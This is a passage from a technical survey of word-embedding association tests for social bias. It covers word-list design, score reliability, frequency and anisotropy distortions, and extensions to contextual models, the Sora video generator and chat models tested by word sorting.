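To avoid missing words, Chaloner and Maldonado also built lists from each corpus's own vocabulary. They clustered the vectors, picked the most male and most female words in each cluster by association score, and ran WEAT on those words. Many of the resulting lists had a d of 1.97, close to the maximum. This method is useful for finding candidates, such as a food cluster with "juicy_steaks" on the male side and "cakes_cupcakes" on the female side. But the high d does not validate them, because the words were selected for their extreme scores. A fair test would need different text or different gender words.

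### How many words, and how stable the scores are

*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) requires at least eight words for each concept so that the list represents it adequately. A longer list reduces the influence of chance, but it does not help if the words represent the wrong concept.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested how consistent gender scores are. They trained word2vec and GloVe 32 times on each of three text collections (two sections of Reddit and a set of Wikipedia articles), changing only the random starting values. They scored each word against 23 pairs such as "father" and "mother". For most words the scores were acceptably stable from one training run to the next, with an intraclass correlation above 0.6. (This statistic is 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly and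 near 0 when the differences are mostly noise.) Scores for rare words were less stable. With word2vec on the Wikipedia articles, about 0.1% of the full vocabulary had a correlation below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words.

Du and colleagues also compared three scoring formulas, which they treat as "raters": the difference between two cosines, the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean male or female, and RIPA, which the next part of this section explains. The intraclass correlation between the formulas was low, but the ordinary correlations between their scores for words were between 0.84 and 0.92. This can happen because an intraclass correlation drops when one formula spreads its scores more widely than another, while an ordinary correlation does not depend on such differences. The formulas seem to agree fairly well on which words are more male or female, but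 less well on the size of the difference.

To find out whether the words on one list behave alike, Du and colleagues computed Cronbach's alpha:

α = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' individual variances / variance of their total)

Here t is the number of words, and the variances are taken over the gender pairs. If the words' scores rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the individual variances, and α approaches 1. Most lists from the 2017 gender tests passed the usual threshold of 0.7. The mathematics list scored high on Reddit's science forum but low on its history forum, so a list's reliability depends on the corpus and has to be checked for each one.

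The 23 gender pairs together also passed the threshold, although *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) found that scores depend heavily on the chosen pair and on details such as whether a word is singular or plural. Both results can hold because alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 equally variable pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 between them is enough for an alpha of 0.7, whereas eight pairs would need 0.23. A long list can therefore give a stable average even when its pairs are only weakly correlated, but researchers should not rely on a single pair such as "he" and "she".

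The WEAT permutation test does not capture this uncertainty, because it only reshuffles the target words already on the lists. Mirzaev and colleagues suggest treating a list as a sample from all the words that could have been on it. They drew new lists at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, and recomputed a related measure of gender bias each time, a method that also works for d. A Reddit forum about politics had appeared more biased than one about pictures, but resampling showed that the difference was well within the variation from word choice (p above 0.5). The difference between the programming and politics forums remained significant (p below 0.001).

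### Unequal frequencies and RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can report an association where the text has none. Their proof concerns an idealised word2vec model that reproduces the co-occurrence statistics of its training text exactly. In such a model, the dot product of two vectors (the numerator of the cosine) reflects how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that "door" is equally associated with "male" and "female" by this standard, so that its dot product with each is 2. To get the cosines, we also divide by the vectors' lengths, and these depend on how frequent the words are. If the vectors for "door", "male" and "female" have lengths of 2, 5 and 4, then

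cos(door, male) = 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.20
cos(door, female) = 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25

"Door" now leans female by 0.05, although nothing in the text connects it with women. Its association score would be zero only if "male" and "female" were equally common.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but this proof doesn't support so strong a claim. A difference in frequency pushes scores in one direction, so it can hide a real association as easily as create a false one. In a full WEAT, the difference affects both target sets, and part of the effect cancels when we subtract one set's scores from the other's. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because most male words have a female counterpart of roughly equal frequency. In English Wikipedia, this is true of "boy" and "girl" but not of the pronouns, since "he" occurs 11.8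 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

Their alternative is the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a word w and a single pair of words x and y, such as "man" and "woman", it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

where the dot stands for the dot product and the bars for length. With several pairs, the direction (x − y) / |x − y| gives way to the first principal component of all the differences, roughly the one direction that best summarises them. In the example above, the two dot products are equal, so their difference is zero and so is the RIPA score. For the idealised word2vec model, RIPA equals a constant times log(p(w|x) / p(w|y)), where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. This allowed Ethayarajh and colleagues to compare the gender association in a text with the association in the vectors trained on it.

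Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in Wikipedia's text with those in word vectors trained on it, averaging over ten gender pairs and ignoring the direction of each association. The average for 200 randomly chosen neutral words barely changed, from 0.125 in the text to 0.119 in the vectors. It rose from 0.253 to 0.450 for 68 words from stereotyped analogies, and from 0.231 to 0.522 for 164 words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen". The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.19 to 1.05, probably because training also moves "nurse" towards "woman" through other words that occur near both. The exact figures depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate or assume, but a wrong constant would not easily explain why the stereotyped words changed and the neutral ones did not.

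RIPA also has drawbacks. It requires word pairs, and words such as "Jamal" and "sunshine" have no natural partner. *Bad Seeds* shows that the pairing matters. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in a list of gender pairs, the single dominant direction disappeared, but when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the main direction explained more of the variation than before. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* reports no RIPA scores for associations that run through an intermediate concept, partly because RIPA needs pairs. RIPA also has no significance test, and Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that none is possible from vectors alone, because whether an association is spurious depends on how many times the words occurred together. In Du and colleagues' comparison, scores from RIPA and the ordinary cosine formula had a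 correlation of 0.92 across words, so switching usually changes the ranking only a little.

### What remains when the text is shuffled

Frequency can distort scores well beyond this theoretical case. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, scored every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, using the 2017 lists of male and female terms. Common words tended to lean male with both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words tended to lean female with GloVe. To test whether Wikipedia's content caused this pattern, they shuffled the corpus's 1.7 billion words, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context, and trained new vectors. They did this five times and averaged the scores. Common words still tended to lean male, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

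Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe are closer to male terms than to female ones, compared with 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. They took this as direct evidence that everyday English treats men as the default, but the percentages alone cannot support that conclusion because the same pattern appears in text without any meaning. Men may still be the default in English writing, and the pronoun counts, which require no vectors, are evidence for this.

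In companion experiments, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random sentences containing "he" from real text until the word occurred only 10,000 times, against 3.3 million for "she". On average, this left the contexts of "he" unchanged. In GloVe, "war" and "battle" then scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" leaned male. In fastText, every word they tested leaned female. Varying the frequency of "european" against "african" and of "poor" against "rich" produced similar distortions. First names can differ this much in frequency in ordinary English, though pronouns never do.

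Minority names are usually rarer than majority names, which puts the best-known WEAT result in question. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas of the United States. They trained word2vec on a million tweets from all the areas together, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. For each area they ran WEAT with the European-American and African-American names of the 2017 tests, and compared the scores with five other measures of racial attitudes or conditions. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, with an asterisk for p below 0.05:

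| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAT score | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Self-reported preference for White people | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.12 | −0.08 |

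The associations in the first column are significant but negative, the opposite of what one would expect if WEAT measured racial bias. Areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had lower anti-Black scores. All five associations remain significant under the standard controls, which include poverty, education and region, but none does after van Loon and colleagues control for how often Black names occur relative to White names.

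They attribute this to people using positive words more often than negative ones, and to word2vec's tendency to place frequent words near other frequent words. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. Black names are rare in tweets from places where few Black people live, so a high score mostly identifies those places. The evidence is weakest for segregation, whose coefficient of −0.12 is the same as under the standard controls, where it was significant. The study does not refute the 2017 result, which came from a different algorithm (GloVe) and far more text. But after the 2017 paper removed the rarest names, the remaining ones were still not equally common, so frequency may account for some of that result too.

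### Counting co-occurrences, and other remedies

A user who has the text can avoid vectors altogether. Valentini and colleagues recommend a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often words occur together with how often they would by chance. The difference between a word's PMI with list A and its PMI with list B simplifies to

bias(x) = log(P(x|A) / P(x|B))

where P(x|A) is the probability of finding x near a word from A. If "nurse" makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female terms and 10 of every 100,000 near male terms, the bias is log 3, or about 1.1. Doubling the number of male terms in the text makes no difference as long as the words around them stay the same. This is also the log ratio that RIPA tries to recover from the vectors. On both real and shuffled Wikipedia, the PMI scores showed no clear trend with frequency, though they leaned slightly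 male throughout.

PMI counts only words that occur close to each other. It misses a link between a name and "pleasant" that comes only from shared contexts, which WEAT can detect, so word lists for PMI need more synonyms. Rare words are a problem for PMI too. Valentini and colleagues use a constant of 0.01 to keep the logarithm defined when a count is zero. A word that occurs twice near female terms and never near male ones then has a ratio of about 200 to 1, before any adjustment for how common the terms are. Counting also requires the original text, so it is not possible with only a downloaded file of vectors.

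Researchers can also train vectors that carry less information about frequency. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, compared three alternatives to word2vec on 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets:

- Frequency-agnostic embeddings come from a network that learns to prevent a second network from guessing whether a word is rare. They take longer to train and need a lot of text.
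- A BERT model with extra training on the articles has vectors for rare words too, but it expects sentences, and WEAT supplies isolated words.
- Averaging BERT's vectors for a word over all the sentences that contain it solves that problem, but is slow on a large corpus.

Both BERT methods may also bring in associations from BERT's original training text, and contextual models have another distortion, in which vectors crowd into a few directions. Spliethöver and colleagues judged each method by whether it found the differences between liberal and conservative outlets that they expected from psychological research on stereotypes. The alternatives matched these expectations more closely than word2vec did, but not fully. This standard is uncertain because the research mostly concerns people's attitudes, which the articles may not reflect.

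The easiest remedy is to use two target lists whose words are equally common. The distortion in shuffled text depends on how common a word is, so it should then largely cancel. For minority names, this may mean leaving out the most distinctive ones, which are often the rarest, and the shorter list then represents the group less well.

### Lists for caste, religion and region

American categories do not cover the main social divisions of other countries. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 540 billion tokens of machine-written text in ten Indian languages for training language models, and used WEAT to check it for bias. They trained separate fastText vectors for each language and tested five dimensions: gender, caste, race, religion, and regional or linguistic identity. They compiled the target and attribute lists for each language by hand, with 18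 to 20 terms per list.

The 2017 lists contain nothing on caste or on India's regions, so translating them would not have been enough. But new lists, unlike the 2017 lists, are not linked to published human experiments, so their validity depends on the curators' knowledge of which stereotypes exist. An Indian surname may also indicate caste, religion and region at once, so a caste test built on surnames could partly measure religion. Hindi nouns have a grammatical gender, and many adjectives and verbs change their endings to agree with it. A word for an object may therefore lie close to feminine words for grammatical reasons unrelated to women.

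Manoj and colleagues interpret scores above 1.0 as signs of stronger stereotypes. With 18 to 20 words in each target list, random divisions of the words give a d with a standard deviation of about 0.32 or 0.33, so a score of 1.0 is about three standard deviations from zero and unlikely to be chance. But the score measures how cleanly the lists separate, not how strong the stereotype is. The source of any association is also unclear. About 70% of the tokens come from models that wrote in Indian languages based on English web documents, and another 10% are translations of English synthetic text. A high caste score could therefore reflect the English sources, patterns the models introduced or the translation much more directly than it reflects what Hindi speakers write.

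### A procedure for choosing and reporting lists

1. Write down which groups, which association and which text the test concerns, and fix the lists before computing any score. If you try several versions, report them all.
2. Ask people who know the language and the groups to read sentences from the text that contain each word. Drop words that usually mean something else there, and words that already contain the association under test.
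3. Count every word in the text. Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a test for individual social media users, favour frequent words, balance the lengths of the lists, remove near-duplicates and record how many words the model actually covers. Also compare the frequencies of the two target lists and of the two attribute lists, since two lists of common words can still differ tenfold.
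4. Use at least eight words per list after removing missing ones. Resample the lists and publish the resulting range for d.
5. Repeat the test with a second set of lists that someone else has compiled, and with PMI if you have the text. If the direction changes, report that as the finding.
6. If you can train vectors yourself, run the same lists on a shuffled copy of the text. A d far from zero there comes from frequency. This takes time: on a four-core desktop computer, Valentini and colleagues needed about half an hour for each of GloVe's 100 passes through Wikipedia.
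7. Publish the full lists with their sources, the reasons for each choice and the word counts. If anyone may train a model to lower the score, keep one set of lists out of that training.

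## Applying the test to contextual models, video generators and chat models

Contextual models compute a new vector each time a word appears, BERT from the whole sentence and GPT-2 from the words so far. To run WEAT on one, researchers have to choose sentences to put the words in, a layer to read the vectors from, and a way to handle words that the model splits into pieces.

### Template sentences

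May and colleagues' Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into several templates designed to add as little meaning as possible, which gives sentences such as "This is Katie" and "There is love". The model turns each sentence into a single vector, and SEAT applies WEAT's formulas to these vectors. The table shows d for three contextual models from 2018 and for a baseline that averages the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words. An asterisk marks results significant at 0.01 after correction for the number of tests.

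| Test | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | single words | 1.50* | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| flowers, insects | sentences | 1.56* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
| European-American, African-American names | single words | 1.41* | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| European-American, African-American names | sentences | 0.52* | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| male, female names and career | single words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
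| male, female names and career | sentences | 1.74* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The contextual models look less biased than GloVe, but with single words they also barely separate flowers from insects, so the test may not work on them. Across all the tests, effects were usually smaller with sentences than with single words, but more of them were significant. This must be partly because each word appears in several sentences. The permutation test treats "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" as separate items, even though both contain the same name, and p falls as the number of items grows.

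Some p-values differ widely between tests that should give similar results. The test of mathematics and arts and the test of science and arts give similar results with GloVe, but with BERT's sentence vectors p is 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and with GPT it is 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. Three tests of European-American and African-American names measure the same association with different lists, yet ELMo's p-values for them are 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. May and colleagues conclude that the sentences for a concept such as "pleasant" do not form a coherent group in these models, so a result may not hold for other words or templates. They also suspect that cosine similarity is a poor measure of relatedness in these models.

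Sentences can be used to test stereotypes that no single word expresses. Psychologists have found that people tend to see women who clearly succeed in stereotypically male jobs as less likeable than equally successful men. May and colleagues adapted that experiment into sentences about engineers "with superior technical skills", with women's names in one set and men's in the other. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant association in the engineer sentences. Some models associated women's names with incompetence, but only in the neutral templates.

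A sentence vector also mixes the name with the rest of the template. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the templates but used only the vector of the tested word. Of its 21 tests on combinations of race and gender, 71% were significant in one version of BERT and 38% in another.

### Sampling real sentences

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, gave up templates altogether. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes sentences that contain the WEAT words from 500 million Reddit comments of 2014, and the model computes a vector for the word in each sentence. CEAT then picks one of these vectors at random for every word on the four lists and calculates an ordinary d. With 20 words and only two sentences for each, there are already 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations,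 so Guo and Caliskan draw 10,000 at random and pool the results:

pooled d = (sum of vᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of vᵢ), where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is the variance of the association scores within that sample, and σ² is the estimated variance of d between samples. The formula comes from meta-analysis, where it gives more weight to more precise studies. In CEAT the weights probably make little difference, because Vᵢ is a variance of small differences between cosines, while σ² is a variance of d, which can range from −2 to 2. When σ² is much larger than Vᵢ, the weights are nearly equal and the pooled d is close to a plain average.

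| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| instruments, weapons | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European-American, African-American names | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| male, female names and career | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Guo and Caliskan call ELMo the most biased of the four models and GPT-2 the least. They suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its sentence, the less the vector reflects general stereotypes. But the first two rows suggest that the test may work poorly on GPT-2. By this measure, weapons are slightly more pleasant than musical instruments in GPT-2, which is more likely to be a measurement error than an association GPT-2 learned from the web. If the test misses such an obvious difference, its low scores for race and gender are weak evidence that GPT-2 has little bias.

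The p-values don't help, because every result in the table has a p below 10⁻³⁰. If d varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.004, so even a pooled d of 0.02 is five standard errors from zero. BERT's result for one of the name tests is 0.02, with a p below 10⁻⁷. Drawing more samples would lower p further without adding any new names or attribute words.

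Guo and Caliskan also ran the tests with the same sentences for all four models and report that the choice of sentences makes little difference, but their table shows some large changes. BERT's d for names and careers drops from 0.92 to 0.41, and GPT-2's d for European-American and African-American names rises from −0.19 to 0.09. They acknowledge that Reddit comments reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

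Guo and Caliskan's other main finding is that associations with African-American and Mexican-American women are stronger than those with race or gender alone. In ELMo, the effect size d reaches 1.51 for Mexican-American women compared with European-American men. But they had used GloVe to pick attribute words closely associated with these groups, which favours a high score in any model trained on similar text.

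### Anisotropy and whitening

GPT-2's strange scores probably arise because its vectors point in nearly the same direction, which makes any two words look almost identical by cosine. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (August 2026), Ono, Ross and Saiki averaged the cosines between 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models. The average was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe, 0.82 in BERT, 0.95 in RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and 0.997 in GPT-2. This crowding of vectors into a few directions is called anisotropy.

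A few directions dominate the cosines, which can distort WEAT. If the words on one list happen to lie further along such a direction than the words on another, the difference affects d whether or not it has anything to do with meaning. High cosines don't distort WEAT on their own, because adding the same amount to every cosine cancels out when we subtract one mean from another, and shrinking all the cosines by the same factor leaves d unchanged.

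Whitening gives every direction equal weight. Ono and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Run up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the model (or, for a static embedding, take up to 100,000 words from its vocabulary) and compute the vectors' mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ.
2. Find the directions along which the vectors vary independently, and the variance in each. Add 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by almost nothing.
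3. Subtract μ from the vector of each WEAT word, then divide its component along each direction by the square root of that direction's variance. In matrix form, z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ).
4. Calculate d and p from the new vectors as usual.

Two words have the vectors (12, 0.5) and (12, −0.5) in a model whose vectors have a mean of (10, 0) and standard deviations of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Their cosine is 143.75 / 144.25, or 0.997. Subtracting the mean gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.88. Dividing by the standard deviations then gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, so the two words looked the same only because of a component that nearly every word shares.

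Ono and colleagues use a variant called ZCA whitening because it moves the vectors as little as possible. The choice of variant doesn't affect WEAT, because every exact whitening transformation turns the dot product of two centred vectors, x and y, into x · Σ⁻¹y, and so produces the same cosines and the same d.

For the contextual models, Ono and colleagues averaged each word's final-layer vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. They then ran the ten tests from 2017 on all seven models. After whitening, 48 of the 70 results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 significance threshold, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it.

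To check whether whitening improves the cosines, they compared the cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. The last column below gives the rank correlation between the cosines and one set of ratings, WordSim-353, before and after whitening. SimCSE-RoBERTa is a version of RoBERTa with extra training that spreads its vectors apart.

| Model | Test | d before | d after | Agreement with human similarity ratings |
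|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | instruments, weapons | −0.87 | 1.05 | 0.26 → 0.62 |
| GPT-2 | names from the résumé experiment | 0.94 | −0.33 | 0.26 → 0.62 |
| BERT | names from the résumé experiment | 1.19 | 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| word2vec | mathematics, arts | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | instruments, weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 | 0.54 → 0.53 |

The case for whitening GPT-2 is strong because it more than doubles the model's agreement with human ratings and makes musical instruments score as more pleasant than weapons, as they do in nearly every other model and among people. The score of −0.87 before whitening was a strong association in the wrong direction (one-sided p = 0.9993), although the paper classifies it as non-significant.

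Eight of the 12 results that vanished are from tests of European-American and African-American names. Ono and colleagues conclude that anisotropy had inflated these scores, though they cannot explain why it would inflate race tests in particular. This finding would be important because the race tests are the best-known WEAT results, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Of the 12 results that vanished after whitening, only six come from models in which whitening clearly improved agreement with human ratings of words (GloVe, BERT and GPT-2), and those six are all race tests. The other six come from word2vec and the two SimCSE models, where that agreement hardly changed or fell slightly. On a benchmark of whole sentences, agreement fell significantly in those three models and in BERT. The drop in BERT matters less, because WEAT compares words and BERT's word scores rose. Word2vec had little anisotropy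 to correct, so the loss of its association between mathematics and men does not show that the association was spurious. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, whitening nearly erased the difference between instruments and weapons. If the absence of that difference in GPT-2 before whitening is a sign of distortion, its near disappearance from SimCSE-RoBERTa after whitening must be one too.

The eight race results also amount to fewer than eight independent findings. Two of the three race tests use the same names and should differ only in their attribute words, but in both GloVe and word2vec their d values match to two decimal places, both before and after whitening. The two tests therefore probably used the same attribute words too. The similarity ratings mostly concern ordinary words, so they don't show whether whitening improves the vectors of first names.

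Ono and colleagues used only one reference corpus and did not vary the constant of 0.001. They recommend publishing the whitened scores alongside the original ones. It also makes sense to check the flower and instrument tests first and distrust any version of the vectors that fails them.

### Videos from Sora

Researchers have extended the test to images, speech and, most recently, video. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, could not read the vectors inside Sora, a closed OpenAI system, so they typed prompts into its web page by hand and downloaded 3,660 five-second videos, in 122 sets of 30. They encoded 20 frames of each video with CLIP, a separate model that produces vectors for images, and averaged the frame vectors into one vector per video. The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) then follows the same steps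 as WEAT, with sets of videos in place of word lists. A single-category version compares one set, such as videos of engineers, with videos of men and of women.

As a check, they generated videos for ten themes from a collection of images that people had rated for pleasantness. The correlation between the ratings and the videos' scores was 0.91. However, five of the themes (such as lakes and rainbows) have ratings between 6.2 and 6.4 and the other five (such as war and tumours) between 1.3 and 1.7, so any measure that separates the two groups would correlate highly with the ratings.

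Videos of European Americans were closer to pleasant videos than videos of African Americans were (d = 1.13), and videos of women were closer than videos of men (d = 1.07). The racial difference was large among men (d = 1.41) but small and non-significant among women (d = 0.24). Because the vectors come from CLIP, these scores reflect both the content of Sora's videos and CLIP's associations with that content. For occupations and awards, Sun and colleagues asked people to count the men and the European Americans in the videos, and the counts agreed with the direction of the scores. They report no similar check of whether people find one group's videos more pleasant.

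Sun and colleagues also tested 17 occupations. The gender scores correlated at 0.93 with men's share of each workforce, and the race scores correlated at 0.83 with White people's share. For seven awards, the race scores correlated at 0.99 with the share of winners who are not Black, but this result depends heavily on the Nobel Peace Prize, where about 11% of laureates are Black, compared with 3% for literature and 1% or less for the other five awards.

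The score can be near zero even when the videos are extremely imbalanced. For doctors, the gender d was −0.04, although people judged more than 27 of the 30 videos to show men. Clothes and props associated with the job apparently influenced the vectors, along with the person's gender. When Sun and colleagues used videos of male doctors and female doctors as the attribute sets, which cancels the effect of the white coat, d rose above 0.8.

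They then added a sentence to the occupation and award prompts asking Sora to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. The scores shifted towards women and Black people almost regardless of their starting point. For engineers and other jobs associated with men or White people, this brought d close to zero. Videos of nurses and primary school teachers, which were already mostly female, became even more female. Janitors and postal workers became more associated with Black people, which Sun and colleagues describe as making the bias worse.

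Before the sentence was added, however, the videos for all five occupations they class as Black-associated leaned towards White people, by 0.27 on average. With the sentence, the videos of janitors and postal workers leaned towards Black people instead. About 60% of American janitors are White and 18% are Black, so the new janitor videos do not match the workforce either. The sentence seems to have shifted the scores by a fixed amount in one direction, which reduces bias for some jobs and creates or increases it for others.

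### Chat models with open weights

A similar request changes the internal vectors of chat models. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four small open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It measured how far a vector extends along the direction that best separates the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words of the 2017 tests, avoiding cosines because of anisotropy. For other words, this position correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.75 to 0.87.

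Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts that described a person by twelve attributes, including age, race, religion and social class, and tracked the vector for the word "person" as the attributes changed. After they asked the model to review the description for bias, the variance in pleasantness between descriptions fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model. But the measured bias for some pairs of groups increased, which they interpret as self-reflection amplifying those biases.

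Some of this increase may come from how the measure is calculated. Like d, their measure for a pair of groups divides the gap between the groups by the standard deviation. If the variance falls by 80%, the standard deviation falls to 45% of what it was, so the measure would rise by 12% even if the gap shrank by half.

### Asking the model to sort words

Companies do not usually give outsiders access to the internal vectors of their chat models. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a critical review of methods for contextual models, includes an approach that uses the probabilities a model assigns to missing words in a sentence, but companies often withhold these too for closed models. The method in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs only the model's answers. PNAS published a later version of the study in 2025.

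Their prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and tells it to write one of two names, say Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = Julia's family words / all Julia's words + Ben's career words / all Ben's words − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Suppose there are seven family words and seven career words, and the model gives Julia three family words and one career word, and Ben the rest. Dividing by the number of words each name receives gives a score of 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. Bai and colleagues' example instead divides by the seven words in each category, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The second version is more practical because the first is undefined if the model assigns every word to the same name.

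Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes and found bias in the expected direction for 19. GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on ordinary benchmarks, and in 98% of the ambiguous cases on one of them, it correctly answered that it lacked the information to decide. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Some of this effect may come from the colour words themselves, since English uses "dark" and "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with people. The effect was weaker with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic ones.

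To connect the associations with behaviour, Bai and colleagues had the models choose between two people. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models disadvantaged the marginalised group significantly more often than half the time. In GPT-4, each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a score of 0 meant even odds, a score of 1 would mean a 73% chance of such a decision.

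This link is weaker evidence than it appears. Bai and colleagues put both tasks into a single prompt, so GPT-4's decision may simply have followed the word assignments it had just produced. They also built the decisions around the same stereotypes as the word lists. The bias was smaller when they asked for a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time.

The word-sorting score predicted GPT-4's decisions better than a score computed from vectors did. But the vectors came from a separate OpenAI embedding model, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4's internal associations are less informative than its answers. The two scores correlated at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 when averaged by category.

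A later study of medical decisions, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used the same kind of choice. In one case, ChatGPT-4o had to choose which of two patients, John (White) or Marcus (Black), was better at following treatment. The prompt didn't describe how either behaved, and the model chose John. Across all models and topics, 66.4% of valid decisions assigned the negative option to the marginalised group, where an unbiased model would average 50%.

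### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-sorting test with and without this reasoning, on 15 stereotypes with 50 runs each. These are the average scores:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
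|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in ways other than reasoning, and Llama had no reasoning mode, so it was only instructed to think step by step. Associations between race and guilt fell most. Those involving skin tone and body weight hardly changed, perhaps because words such as "light" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people.

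Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken all automatic associations. To test this, they used words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral but which tend to appear with negative or positive words ("cause damage", "restore peace"). Reasoning did not significantly change the associations of these words. They suggest that reasoning draws on the values a company has trained into its model, which cover social stereotypes but not verbs. They also warn that the models may only have become better at this task, with the same biases still affecting other answers.

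### What changes when answers replace vectors

Sorting tests work on any model that accepts text, and they avoid the distortions that anisotropy and word frequency cause in cosines. They also measure the model's answers, which are what users receive. According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025), the main advantage of vectors is that they show in detail how a model encodes its associations. Answers show this only indirectly, and they also reflect any training that taught the model what not to say.

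Answers are also cruder than cosines because the model has to pick one name for each word, whereas a cosine can be slightly or much higher for one name than for another. If the model always writes the likelier name, a preference of 51% produces the same score as a preference of 99%. Repeating the test with random sampling recovers some of the difference, but the score then varies from run to run. Models also refused about 20% of the time in Bai and colleagues' decision tasks, and a score based on the remaining answers may not represent how a model would have handled the prompts it refused.

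Like WEAT scores, word-sorting scores are not directly comparable with human IAT results, as Bai and colleagues warn. Abramski and colleagues obtain comparable scores for people and models by asking both for the words that a cue brings to mind and analyzing the answers in the same way. The answers form a network in which each cue is linked to its responses. A simulation activates one word, such as a term for a social group, lets the activation spread along the links, and records how much of it reaches a stereotyped word. For gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, the models' biases resembled people's in some respects and differed in others.

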